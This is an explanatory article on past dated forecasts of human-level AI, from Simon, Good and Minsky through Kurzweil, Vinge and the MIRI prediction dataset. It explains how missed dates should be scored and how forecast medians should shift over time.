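# Past predictions of human-level AI and AI disaster: what happened when the dates passed

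## What a dated AI forecast is and what a missed date shows

Since the 1950s, researchers, company executives, professional forecasters and critics have predicted when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human abilities, and some have predicted when it will cause a disaster. Many of their dates have passed. In one of the best-known predictions, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original texts, dates the sentence to 1960 and notes that Simon still expected people to keep a cost advantage in some jobs. The twenty years had passed by 1985 on either dating, and no such machine existed.

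Simon's prediction failed. It is less clear what we can infer from the failure about his judgement, or whether it gave anyone in 1985 a reason to expect a long further wait. Both depend on how sure Simon was and on what he thought would happen if the twenty years passed without it coming true, and we can't learn either from the date alone.

### Terms

A dated forecast names an event and a time by which it will happen. Without the time, nobody can show that the forecast was wrong. At a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser reprints in part, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

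The event in most of these forecasts is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Definitions vary among forecasters. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy required programs that perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, defines as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes physical work such as plumbing, so HLMI sets a higher bar than Davidson's AGI. Simon's "any work" is closer to HLMI.

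Resolution is the ruling on whether the predicted event happened, by criteria fixed beforehand. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) tied AGI to an adversarial Turing test, in which human judges try hard to identify the machine, and the machine competes against a person from the top 5% who can consult experts. Without such criteria, people can disagree about whether the same system meets the forecast. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Neither named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Criteria that name a test must also specify its conditions, because these can change the score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7%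 in the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

Under an October 2025 contract, OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the two companies dropped that condition and agreed that the payments would run to 2030 whether or not AGI was confirmed, according to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press.

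A forecaster's timeline is the full range of dates when they think a given level of AI might arrive, with how likely they think each date is. The median is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that it will have arrived. Newspapers tend to want only the median. Adamczewski advises against reducing a forecast to that single year and prefers to give the dates for a 20% and an 80% chance.

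Calibration and the Brier score are two common ways to assess a long record of probability forecasts. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), usually averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores 0.81, one who gave it 50% scores 0.25, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.04.

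A forecasting rule can be well calibrated and still make poor forecasts. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, examines the rule that a thing will last as long again as it has already lasted. If the rule is applied to every person once in each year of life, exactly half its guesses are too high and half too low, even though it predicts ten more years for a ten-year-old and eighty more for an eighty-year-old.

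### Flat dates, probabilities and conditional warnings

Simon's sentence is a flat date, a prediction that something will happen by a given time, with no probability attached. Sceptics give flat dates too, as in the forum post titled *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*. Few people who talk this way mean that they are certain, although a flat date taken literally expresses certainty and is refuted by a single miss. Readers therefore have to guess what probability the speaker had in mind, and how much a miss counts against the forecast depends heavily on that guess.

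A forecast that gives a probability and a date removes that guesswork. The mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far beyond any human at every intellectual activity, within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but someone who gives events slightly better than even odds expects almost half of them not to happen, so the missed date is evidence against Good's claim but doesn't disprove it.

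Conditional forecasts are harder to score. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it came within the next hundred years, which he thought likely. That range, about 1972 to 1989, passed without one. Either Good misjudged the time or no such brain will arrive by 2059, and it may take until then to find out which.

Warnings of disaster mostly take this form, with "unless something is done" as the condition. If people act and no disaster follows, the outcome is equally consistent with a sound warning that people heeded and with a false alarm. If nobody acts and the date passes without disaster, the warning becomes an ordinary missed forecast and counts against the person who gave it. Cases where people did part of what the warner asked are harder to judge, because the two sides can disagree about whether that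 was enough to count as acting. A warner can prevent much of this ambiguity by naming the measure, the date and the probability in advance.

### How far the date should move

Three forecasters might all give a median wait of 20 years for the same event. If 20 years pass without it, the forecast each should make next depends on the probabilities they originally gave to later dates.

Let S(t) be the chance, as judged at the start, that the event has not happened after t years. For all three, S(20) is one half. Ord describes finding the new median by starting at the present moment on the curve and moving forward until the curve has fallen to half its present height. After 20 years without the event, the new median for all three is the time at which S reaches one quarter.

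| Belief at the start | S(t) | 20% chance by year | 80% chance by year | Median further wait after 20 empty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 0 to 40 years | 1 − t/40 | 8 | 32 | 10 years |
| Constant yearly chance (about 3.4%) | 2^(−t/20) | 6 | 46 | 20 years |
| Heavy-tailed | 1/(1 + t/20) | 5 | 80 | 40 years |

The forecaster who spread the probability evenly over a fixed period has used up half of it and should now say ten years. The one who assumes a constant yearly chance should keep saying twenty years for as long as nothing happens, because the time already passed doesn't change that chance. The one with the heavy-tailed belief, which leaves a large chance of a very long wait, should double the original figure to forty years. Giving the 20% and 80% dates, as Adamczewski recommends, would have distinguished the three forecasts from the start, when their medians were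 identical.

Without other evidence, each year that passes without the predicted event moves the median date later in every row of the table, by half a year under the even spread, one year under the constant chance and two years under the heavy tail. A receding date therefore doesn't prove bad faith, and a forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance should keep giving the same wait, as in "always twenty years away". A forecaster is being evasive if they declare an even spread over forty years and, after twenty, say the median is still twenty years away, when the original spread now puts it at ten. By year 40 the whole range has passed, and that forecaster should admit the forecast was wrong.

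Ord shows that the heavy-tailed curve in the table arises when the yearly chance is constant but unknown. Each year that passes without the event is evidence against the higher values, so the estimated chance falls even though the task hasn't changed. The Open Philanthropy report models AGI this way, treating each year as a trial that might succeed. If the chance in the first year is 1 in 21, the model yields exactly the curve in the table, though Davidson's central figure for the first year is 1 in 300. How fast the estimate falls depends on how firmly the forecaster held it at the start. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a chance of 1 in 100 drops to 1 in 200 after a hundred failed years if the forecaster held it loosely, but only to 1 in 110 if they held it firmly.

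This defence has limits. Ord finds that the heavy tail remains if the yearly chance rises as a power of the time elapsed, but disappears if it rises exponentially. So a forecaster who argues that exponential growth in computing power drives the yearly chance up at the same rate cannot also keep doubling the wait. The tail also eventually fades if the forecaster is sure that the yearly chance exceeds some minimum.

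People seem to handle this kind of reasoning well where they have experience. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) asked 350 undergraduates to predict totals from partial information, such as the final takings of a film that had earned $10 million so far. The best rule differs by subject. For life spans, which cluster around an average, the expected remainder shrinks with age. For terms in the US House of Representatives, it stays roughly constant. For film takings, which have a heavy tail, it grows in proportion to the amount so far. The students' typical guesses followed all three patterns. For the reigns of pharaohs, they used the right kind of rule but guessed too high because they thought a typical reign was nearly twice as long as it was. AGI forecasters have less to go on than the students had with the pharaohs, because there are no earlier arrivals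 of AGI from which to learn the shape or scale of the distribution.

Good's own dates can be checked this way. In 1962 he guessed that machines would outdo human scientists by 1978, sixteen years ahead. In 1970 he guessed about 1994, twenty-four years ahead. The wait had grown by eight years in eight years, which a heavy-tailed belief could produce through the passage of time alone. But Good gave the 1994 date a margin of only ten years either way, which is too narrow for the passage of time alone to justify so large a shift. He may have learnt that the problem was harder than he had thought. If not, his margins were too tight.

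Moving a median date earlier always requires further evidence, because the passing of time alone cannot bring it closer. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project list their median dates for AGI back to 2018. They moved the dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* compares these shifts with those of other forecasters.

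### How heavily a miss counts

How much a missed date counts against a forecaster depends on the probability they gave and the probability a rival gave. Suppose the forecaster gave the event a 90% chance of happening by the date and the rival gave it 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster had given that outcome a 10% chance and the rival 80%, so the evidence favours the rival by 8 to 1. If the forecaster had said 50% instead, the ratio would be 80 to 50, or 1.6 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now place about 89% of their trust in the rival in the first case and about 62% in the second.

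Simon's miss is much more damaging if he meant a 90% chance than if he meant an even chance. His wording suggests a probability closer to 90%, though he never gave a number.

How much weight to give misses by different people depends on whether the misses are independent. Five independent misses at 50% would together favor rivals who had said 20% by about 10 to 1. But if fifty people each gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2000, all fifty forecasts missed because of the same event, and the group deserves little more blame than a single member.

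The same arithmetic applies to theories of AI progress. The Open Philanthropy report weights rival theories by how likely each made the absence of AGI since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth College conference usually taken as the start of the field. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, assumes no prior knowledge. It would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten. Under that rule, 64 years without AGI had a chance of 1 in 65. Under a first-year chance of 1 in 300, they had a chance of 82%, and under 1 in 1,000, 94%. Those 64 years therefore favour either alternative over Laplace's rule by more than 50 to 1, but they favour 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 300 by only 1.14 to 1. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence for a low chance of it by 2036. He put that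 chance at about 8%, leaving out any evidence about how close the technology had come.

Brier scores, which square a forecast's error, blur these differences at the extremes. Forecasters who gave 99% and 99.9% to an event that never came get nearly the same scores, 0.98 and 0.998. Yet the miss favors the rival who said 20% by 80 to 1 over the first and 800 to 1 over the second. A logarithmic score separates the two because it uses the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. Adamczewski objects for similar reasons to using squared error to fit smooth curves to survey answers. One fitted curve turned a respondent's 90% into 99.98%, a squared difference of about 0.01 but a 777-fold difference in the odds.

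### Why early errors are easier to see

Suppose 199 forecasters each name a different year, from year 1 to year 199, for an event that will happen in year 100. As a group they have no bias. By the end of year 60, sixty of the predicted dates have passed, all of them too early, and no forecast has yet proved too late. An observer may well conclude that people in this field always predict events too early. When the event happens in year 100, the 99 forecasters who named later years turn out to have predicted it too late.

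Until AGI arrives, every missed arrival date will have been too early, however good the forecasters were. If a sceptic gave the event a 1% chance and a rival gave it 20%, the date passing without the event favours the sceptic by only 1.24 to 1, whereas the event happening would favour the rival by 20 to 1. A sceptic can therefore look sound for decades with very little evidence behind the reputation. The imbalance is complete for predictions of human extinction, since nobody would be left to record a correct one.

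The record may also overrepresent optimists. Most early AI publications contain nothing about the pace of progress, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason than Simon and Minsky to publish their views. Even the mathematician Claude Shannon, one of the more cautious researchers, thought in 1963 that technological predictions were more often than not far too conservative, because people assume linear growth when growth is exponential.

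Forecasts of smaller events give a fairer sample. A chess title or a benchmark score can be achieved within a few years of the prediction, and an early achievement shows which forecasts were too late.

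## Public predictions of human-level AI from 1950 to 2012

### The founders' dates

Some of the earliest dated forecasts in AI concerned limited events of this kind. Turing (1950), the British mathematician whose theory underlies the modern computer, described an imitation game in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person in writing and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Guessing gives 50%, so the machine had to fool people only briefly and only some of the time, which is well short of human-level intelligence. Turing thought this would take a computer that stored about a billion binary digits, some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester machine he knew. Home computers had that much memory by 2000,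 but no program met his standard until chatbots did in the 2020s, about 25 years late.

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them. Simon read out these predictions at a banquet of operations researchers in November 1957. He added, without giving a date, that computers would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

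Only the chess prediction has a clear resolution. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Whether the predictions about theorems and music came true depends on what counts as "important" and "considerable". Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), a blog post that reprints much of the speech, includes Simon's remark that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting. By a lenient standard, the music prediction was already almost true when Simon made it.

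Simon warned the audience that successful programs were "still very few". One could distinguish the letter A from the letter O, one proved theorems in logic, and one played a fair game of checkers. The confidence came partly from a belief that great chess playing contained the core of human intellect. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recall that the young researchers of the 1950s and 60s held this view. The predicted date was wrong, and so was the theory, since Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess.

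Simon's best-known prediction, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, comes from an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. In the same essay, he predicted which jobs people would keep: rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some unstructured problem solving, and services that require meeting face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, calls the essay "marvelous but somewhat neglected" and treats it as a vision of the late twentieth-century economy. So an economist could admire Simon's forecast of how people and machines would divide work, even though his date for the technology was badly wrong.

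I. J. Good had little basis for the date of 1978 for machines that outdo human scientists. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Scaling it up to a human baby, and then to a baby Newton, would mostly be a matter of money, which Good put at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Good also had a reason to want an early date. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good's 1965 paper, gave better than even odds that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century, and its first sentence claims that human survival depends on building one soon. According to Gizmodo, writers who quote the paper almost always leave that sentence out.

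In 1961 Marvin Minsky, then 33, said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He died in 2016, before this had happened. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s.

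Minsky may never have made the prediction that people most often hold against him. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. Minsky denied it at once in writing and said in the 1990s that Darrach had made the quotation up. Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could roam the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. This doesn't prove that Minsky never said it, but the quotation is weak evidence of what he believed. It is even weaker evidence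 of what the field believed, because Darrach himself reported that Minsky's colleagues thought the timetable wishful and asked for 15 years.

Minsky later recalled that he and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, had thought an intelligent machine would take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest version of that line Muehlhauser could find was from 1977, when McCarthy gave a range of five to 500 years and said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. McCarthy had probably been more hopeful earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 2006 McCarthy said that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

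### Dates drawn from computing power

After the founders missed their deadlines, forecasters began to base their predictions on hardware. They estimated how much computing the human brain does and extended the trend in computer power to find when computers would match it. Moravec did this in the 1970s and 1980s, as did the AI scientist David Waltz in 1988. Moravec put hardware as powerful as the brain ten to forty years away. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine agreed with him. A minority thought single neurons might do far more computing than such estimates assumed, which could leave the computers of 1992 short by a factor of ten billion.

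Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in a March 1993 lecture that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years. Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, so he named specific years to avoid a moving deadline: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The thirty years ran out in March 2023, but the window has four years left. Besides AI, Vinge would have counted superhuman intelligence that arose from computer networks, from close links between people and computers, or from biology.

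Vinge also described what would happen if his prediction failed. If the brain was far more powerful than most people at the workshop thought, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed to sustain it, and the runaway would never begin. In a 2003 note, included in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still found the window reasonable. But he now thought the strongest objection was that engineers might have all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind.

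Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, made the most detailed predictions of this type. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and Kurzweil has consistently said that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) puts the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, in 2045. According to the *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, Kurzweil reached the 2045 date by extrapolating hardware progress until hardware computes far more than all human minds together. Neither 2029 nor 2045 has passed yet.

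For chess, this method worked much better than Simon's intuition. In the mid-1980s, Kurzweil expected a computer to defeat the world champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. Simon had predicted a similar number of years ahead and was off by thirty years. But by the 1980s chess programs had a long record of getting stronger as computers got faster, and there was no such record for general intelligence.

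In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight, which needs a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind, of which the steady growth of computer power is the paper's extreme example, but bad at predicting insight. Mathematicians, for instance, can seldom predict when someone will settle a famous open problem. A forecast that derives human-level AI from computer speed is therefore only as good as its argument that no new insights are needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left that argument out.

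### How Kurzweil's nearer predictions turned out

Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019 make it possible to test his method before 2029. Kurzweil and two separately organised groups of volunteers each graded the 2009 forecasts. Another group graded the 2019 forecasts in 2020.

| Graders | Predictions for | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% (another 12% partly correct) |
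| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers from the website Youtopia | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) reports the two volunteer gradings of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Armstrong recruited the nine volunteers online, and they made 531 judgements on a five-point scale from true to false. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all cover the same ones. In both groups, more than a tenth of the judgements were "cannot decide".

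Kurzweil and the volunteers disagree mainly because they read the predictions differently. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, argues that the forecasts were for decades, not single years, so he counts 12 that were a few years from coming true as "essentially correct". He also reads the wording generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as true because people carried phones in shirt pockets and wore small music players as pins. He says critics who called it false were limiting "personal computer" to a marketing category. He also accuses them of picking out the few misses and ignoring more than a hundred hits.

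Armstrong's instructions, printed in *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, treated wording in nearly the opposite way. A prediction had to make sense in advance, so that someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it, and ambiguous sentences got no benefit of the doubt. The instructions were lenient on timing and difficulty. They allowed two extra years, to 2011, and did not penalize trivial predictions, so "computers will get faster" would count as true.

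That leniency makes the percentages hard to interpret. One volunteer marked as false a prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, then had to mark as true the next prediction in the same passage, that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The second prediction needed no foresight. Other commenters pointed out that many of the forecasts would be right or wrong together, because they all assumed the same trend in computer speed. Comparisons with other futurists help only a little, because each auditor divides and grades predictions differently. Luu's *Futurist predictions* scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and found the predictions of another futurist, John Naisbitt, too vague to score.

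Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy. Specific claims about technology ten years ahead can be wrong in many ways, so getting 30% or 40% right is respectable. The lower score for 2019 suggests that his method is less accurate over longer periods. The 34 volunteers who graded the 2019 predictions gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that an underclass would still exist. They unanimously rated five predictions false, all about virtual reality or three-dimensional projection, such as a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

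Some readers suspected that Kurzweil's predictions were right but too early. If everything took twice as long as he expected, his predictions for 2019 would come true around 2039, and a computer would pass the Turing test around 2059. But language software, which matters most for that test, seems to have come closer to his predictions than hardware and biology did. One reader who checked the 2019 predictions saw no sign of carbon nanotube computer chips, but noted that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had arrived, most of them in the last few years of the period.

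### Ninety-five predictions in one spreadsheet

The Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid two researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, to search the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950. They found 257, which give a broader picture of how the field predicts than a few famous statements can. Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

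To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. If someone gave a date only for partial or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to decide whether the speaker meant a range or an end date. Armstrong published the spreadsheet in *AI timeline prediction data* and invited others to recode it. It included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

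The predictions often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala take this as strong evidence that experts were predicting badly, since experts with real insight into the date should give similar answers. Research on expertise had led them to expect poor predictions. People become good at judgements when they make similar ones repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, but someone predicting human-level AI does so only once or twice and may never find out.

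They also tested the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Sceptics usually say that researchers choose such dates because twenty years is near enough to make their work seem relevant but far enough away that they will have retired before the prediction can fail. Since non-experts had no such career to protect but often chose the same range, Armstrong and Sotala suspected that both groups reached their dates through the same mental habits.

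Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and Armstrong and Sotala found it "uncanny" that the waits they predicted looked like those in the rest. The resemblance tells us less than it seems to, because apart from the oldest predictions, only those with short waits could have failed by then. A prediction made in 1985, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it allowed fewer than 27 years. The cluster is also modest, since almost two-thirds of the predictions in the spreadsheet fall outside it.

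### The error in the comparison of experts

The finding in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) that drew most attention, that AI experts predicted no differently from anyone else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have a column for the method behind each prediction, where 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", the same as the number of experts in the paper, and 33 were not. Sotala suggested that he and Armstrong had misread this column, and both agreed that the finding rested on an error.

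"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that a non-expert relied on what experts said. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument was therefore counted among the "non-experts". Kurzweil, Good, Moravec, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups, because they gave reasons only some of the time. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was in the "expert" group. Grace found only about ten clearly misplaced entries among the 95, besides some doubtful ones, but thought this was enough to make the comparison nearly useless as evidence about experts.

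Armstrong re-sorted the forecasters by occupation and found differences between the groups. The first two columns of figures below are his. The last gives median dates from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection.

| Group | Put AI 10–25 years ahead | Put AI over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
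| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups are tiny, with only six futurists and six people in the "everyone else" row since 2000. Still, researchers who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI) expected it about 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more, or people who expect AGI soon may be the ones who choose to work on it. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

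The correction removes one argument for distrusting experts, but they still disagreed by decades and got little feedback. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had meanwhile studied five well-known cases, including the Dartmouth workshop and Kurzweil's 1999 book, and again judged experts overconfident and their timeline predictions unreliable.

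### Who ends up in the collection

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, entries that were not about general AI, and predictions that repeated one the same person had made within ten years. It also added a few, which left 65 predictions. For each, it recorded the earliest date by which the statement implied that AI was more likely than not. The median of those dates was 2037. This method replaced Armstrong's midpoint rule, which could treat "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" as estimates fifty years apart, a difference few speakers would intend.

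Six predictions from before 1980 stood out because they all gave waits shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, this would happen 1.6% of the time. Later forecasters gave similar waits to one another. Predictions from before and after 2000 had much the same distribution, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and the wait it gave was 0.13. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, so the collection is weak evidence of how opinion changed over the whole period.

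If optimists are more likely than others to publish their views, the collection makes people in general look more optimistic than they were. AI Impacts looked for this bias by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people, who answered because they were asked. Overall, the survey dates were roughly a decade later. AI researchers who made public statements gave a median date of 2051, while those in one set of interviews gave 2062. For a mixed group of technologists, the dates were 2062 and 2085. But about half of the seven comparisons showed little or no gap, and AGI researchers gave a date two years earlier in the interviews than in public statements.

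The true gap between public statements and surveys may be larger. A speaker who agrees that there will be AI by 2060 may privately expect it by 2035, but the collection can record only 2060. Survey respondents more often give their median date directly. The coding therefore makes the dates from public statements too late, yet they are still earlier than the survey dates.

Muehlhauser also found the collection narrow because three groups made about 70% of the 65 forecasts. Five came from the earliest AI scientists. Eighteen came from a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists about transhumanism and the singularity. Another 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel held in 2011 and 2012 with people as varied as Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. MIRI, which sponsored the search, had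 close ties to both the mailing lists and the website that published most of the interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers who knew the machine learning community better would have found fairly different predictions, and he advises against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern of dates.

The evidence is against the Maes-Garreau law, a popular theory about forecasters' motives. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named it in 2007 after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. If the law were true, older forecasters would predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no relationship between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Armstrong and Sotala had earlier compared 55 predictions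 with the forecasters' life expectancies, and only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. Both tests use the same narrow collection of predictions, but it includes many of the futurists the theory was meant to describe.

### Has AI always been twenty years away?

From the early 1970s to the early 1990s, hardly anyone was publicly saying that AI was twenty years away, though people often argue that it has always been twenty years away and that we should therefore discount anyone who says so now. Muehlhauser checked the history behind this argument by reading accounts of the field and looking up the original predictions. He judged that the hype peaked from 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term. The original collection contains only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz.

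Muehlhauser found that the excitement during the AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial products. Companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Senior researchers were already worried about a repeat of the 1960s. At a 1984 panel, they introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn colleagues what would follow if expectations rose too high again.

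Individual forecasters don't fit the saying well either. Good did push his date back, but Vinge and Kurzweil named calendar years and kept to them. Kurzweil's date for a machine passing the Turing test, 2029, was thirty years away in 1999 and is three years away now. If 2029 ends without a machine passing, his prediction will have failed at its original date. The saying fits forecasters as a group better, because new forecasters kept predicting waits about as long as those predicted before them.

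Not everyone shared the early optimism. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, wrote in 1960 that the period in which people and computers would think in partnership might last 10, 15 or 500 years. Claude Shannon thought most technological forecasts were too conservative, but he expected machines that outsmart people only "a long way in the future", if at all. At the 1961 panel where John Pierce of Bell Labs asked Minsky how long he would have to wait, McCarthy called Pierce's picture of computing "almost completely false", and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected adult human-level machines to take more than fifty years.

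The failed predictions that best support the argument therefore come from a handful of people in one period. They knew each other's work, and several of them believed that progress in chess or logic would lead to progress in everything else. Their failures are a good reason to distrust forecasters who, like Simon, reason from a few early demonstrations, but a poor basis for discounting every later forecast by a fixed amount. Forecasters who extrapolate hardware trends or report a survey median could be wrong for quite different reasons and in either direction.

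Muehlhauser also asked whether a careful outsider in the 1960s could have known better. The best critique he found was *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Muehlhauser had expected to side with the AI researchers who dismissed it, but he judged its criticisms of the methods of the day largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He guesses that if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours and a serious attempt at a forecast, he thinks his view would probably have been closer to Shannon's and Pierce's, though he admits that hindsight makes this impossible to check.

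## Dated predictions by company leaders and by sceptics since 2014

Many of the best-known predictions of the past decade come from people who run AI companies and from their critics. The predicted dates are often only a year or two ahead, so many have passed. Some predictions are about capability (what an AI system can do) and others are about adoption (how widely people use it and what happens to jobs). A single sentence can imply both, and one part can prove much more accurate than the other.

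### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Most retellings leave out his hedge, which a physician quoted in The New Republic: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

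After ten years, the United States has more radiologists than it had in 2016. The economist Christoph Herpfer puts the growth at about 10%, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Employers can't find enough radiologists, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

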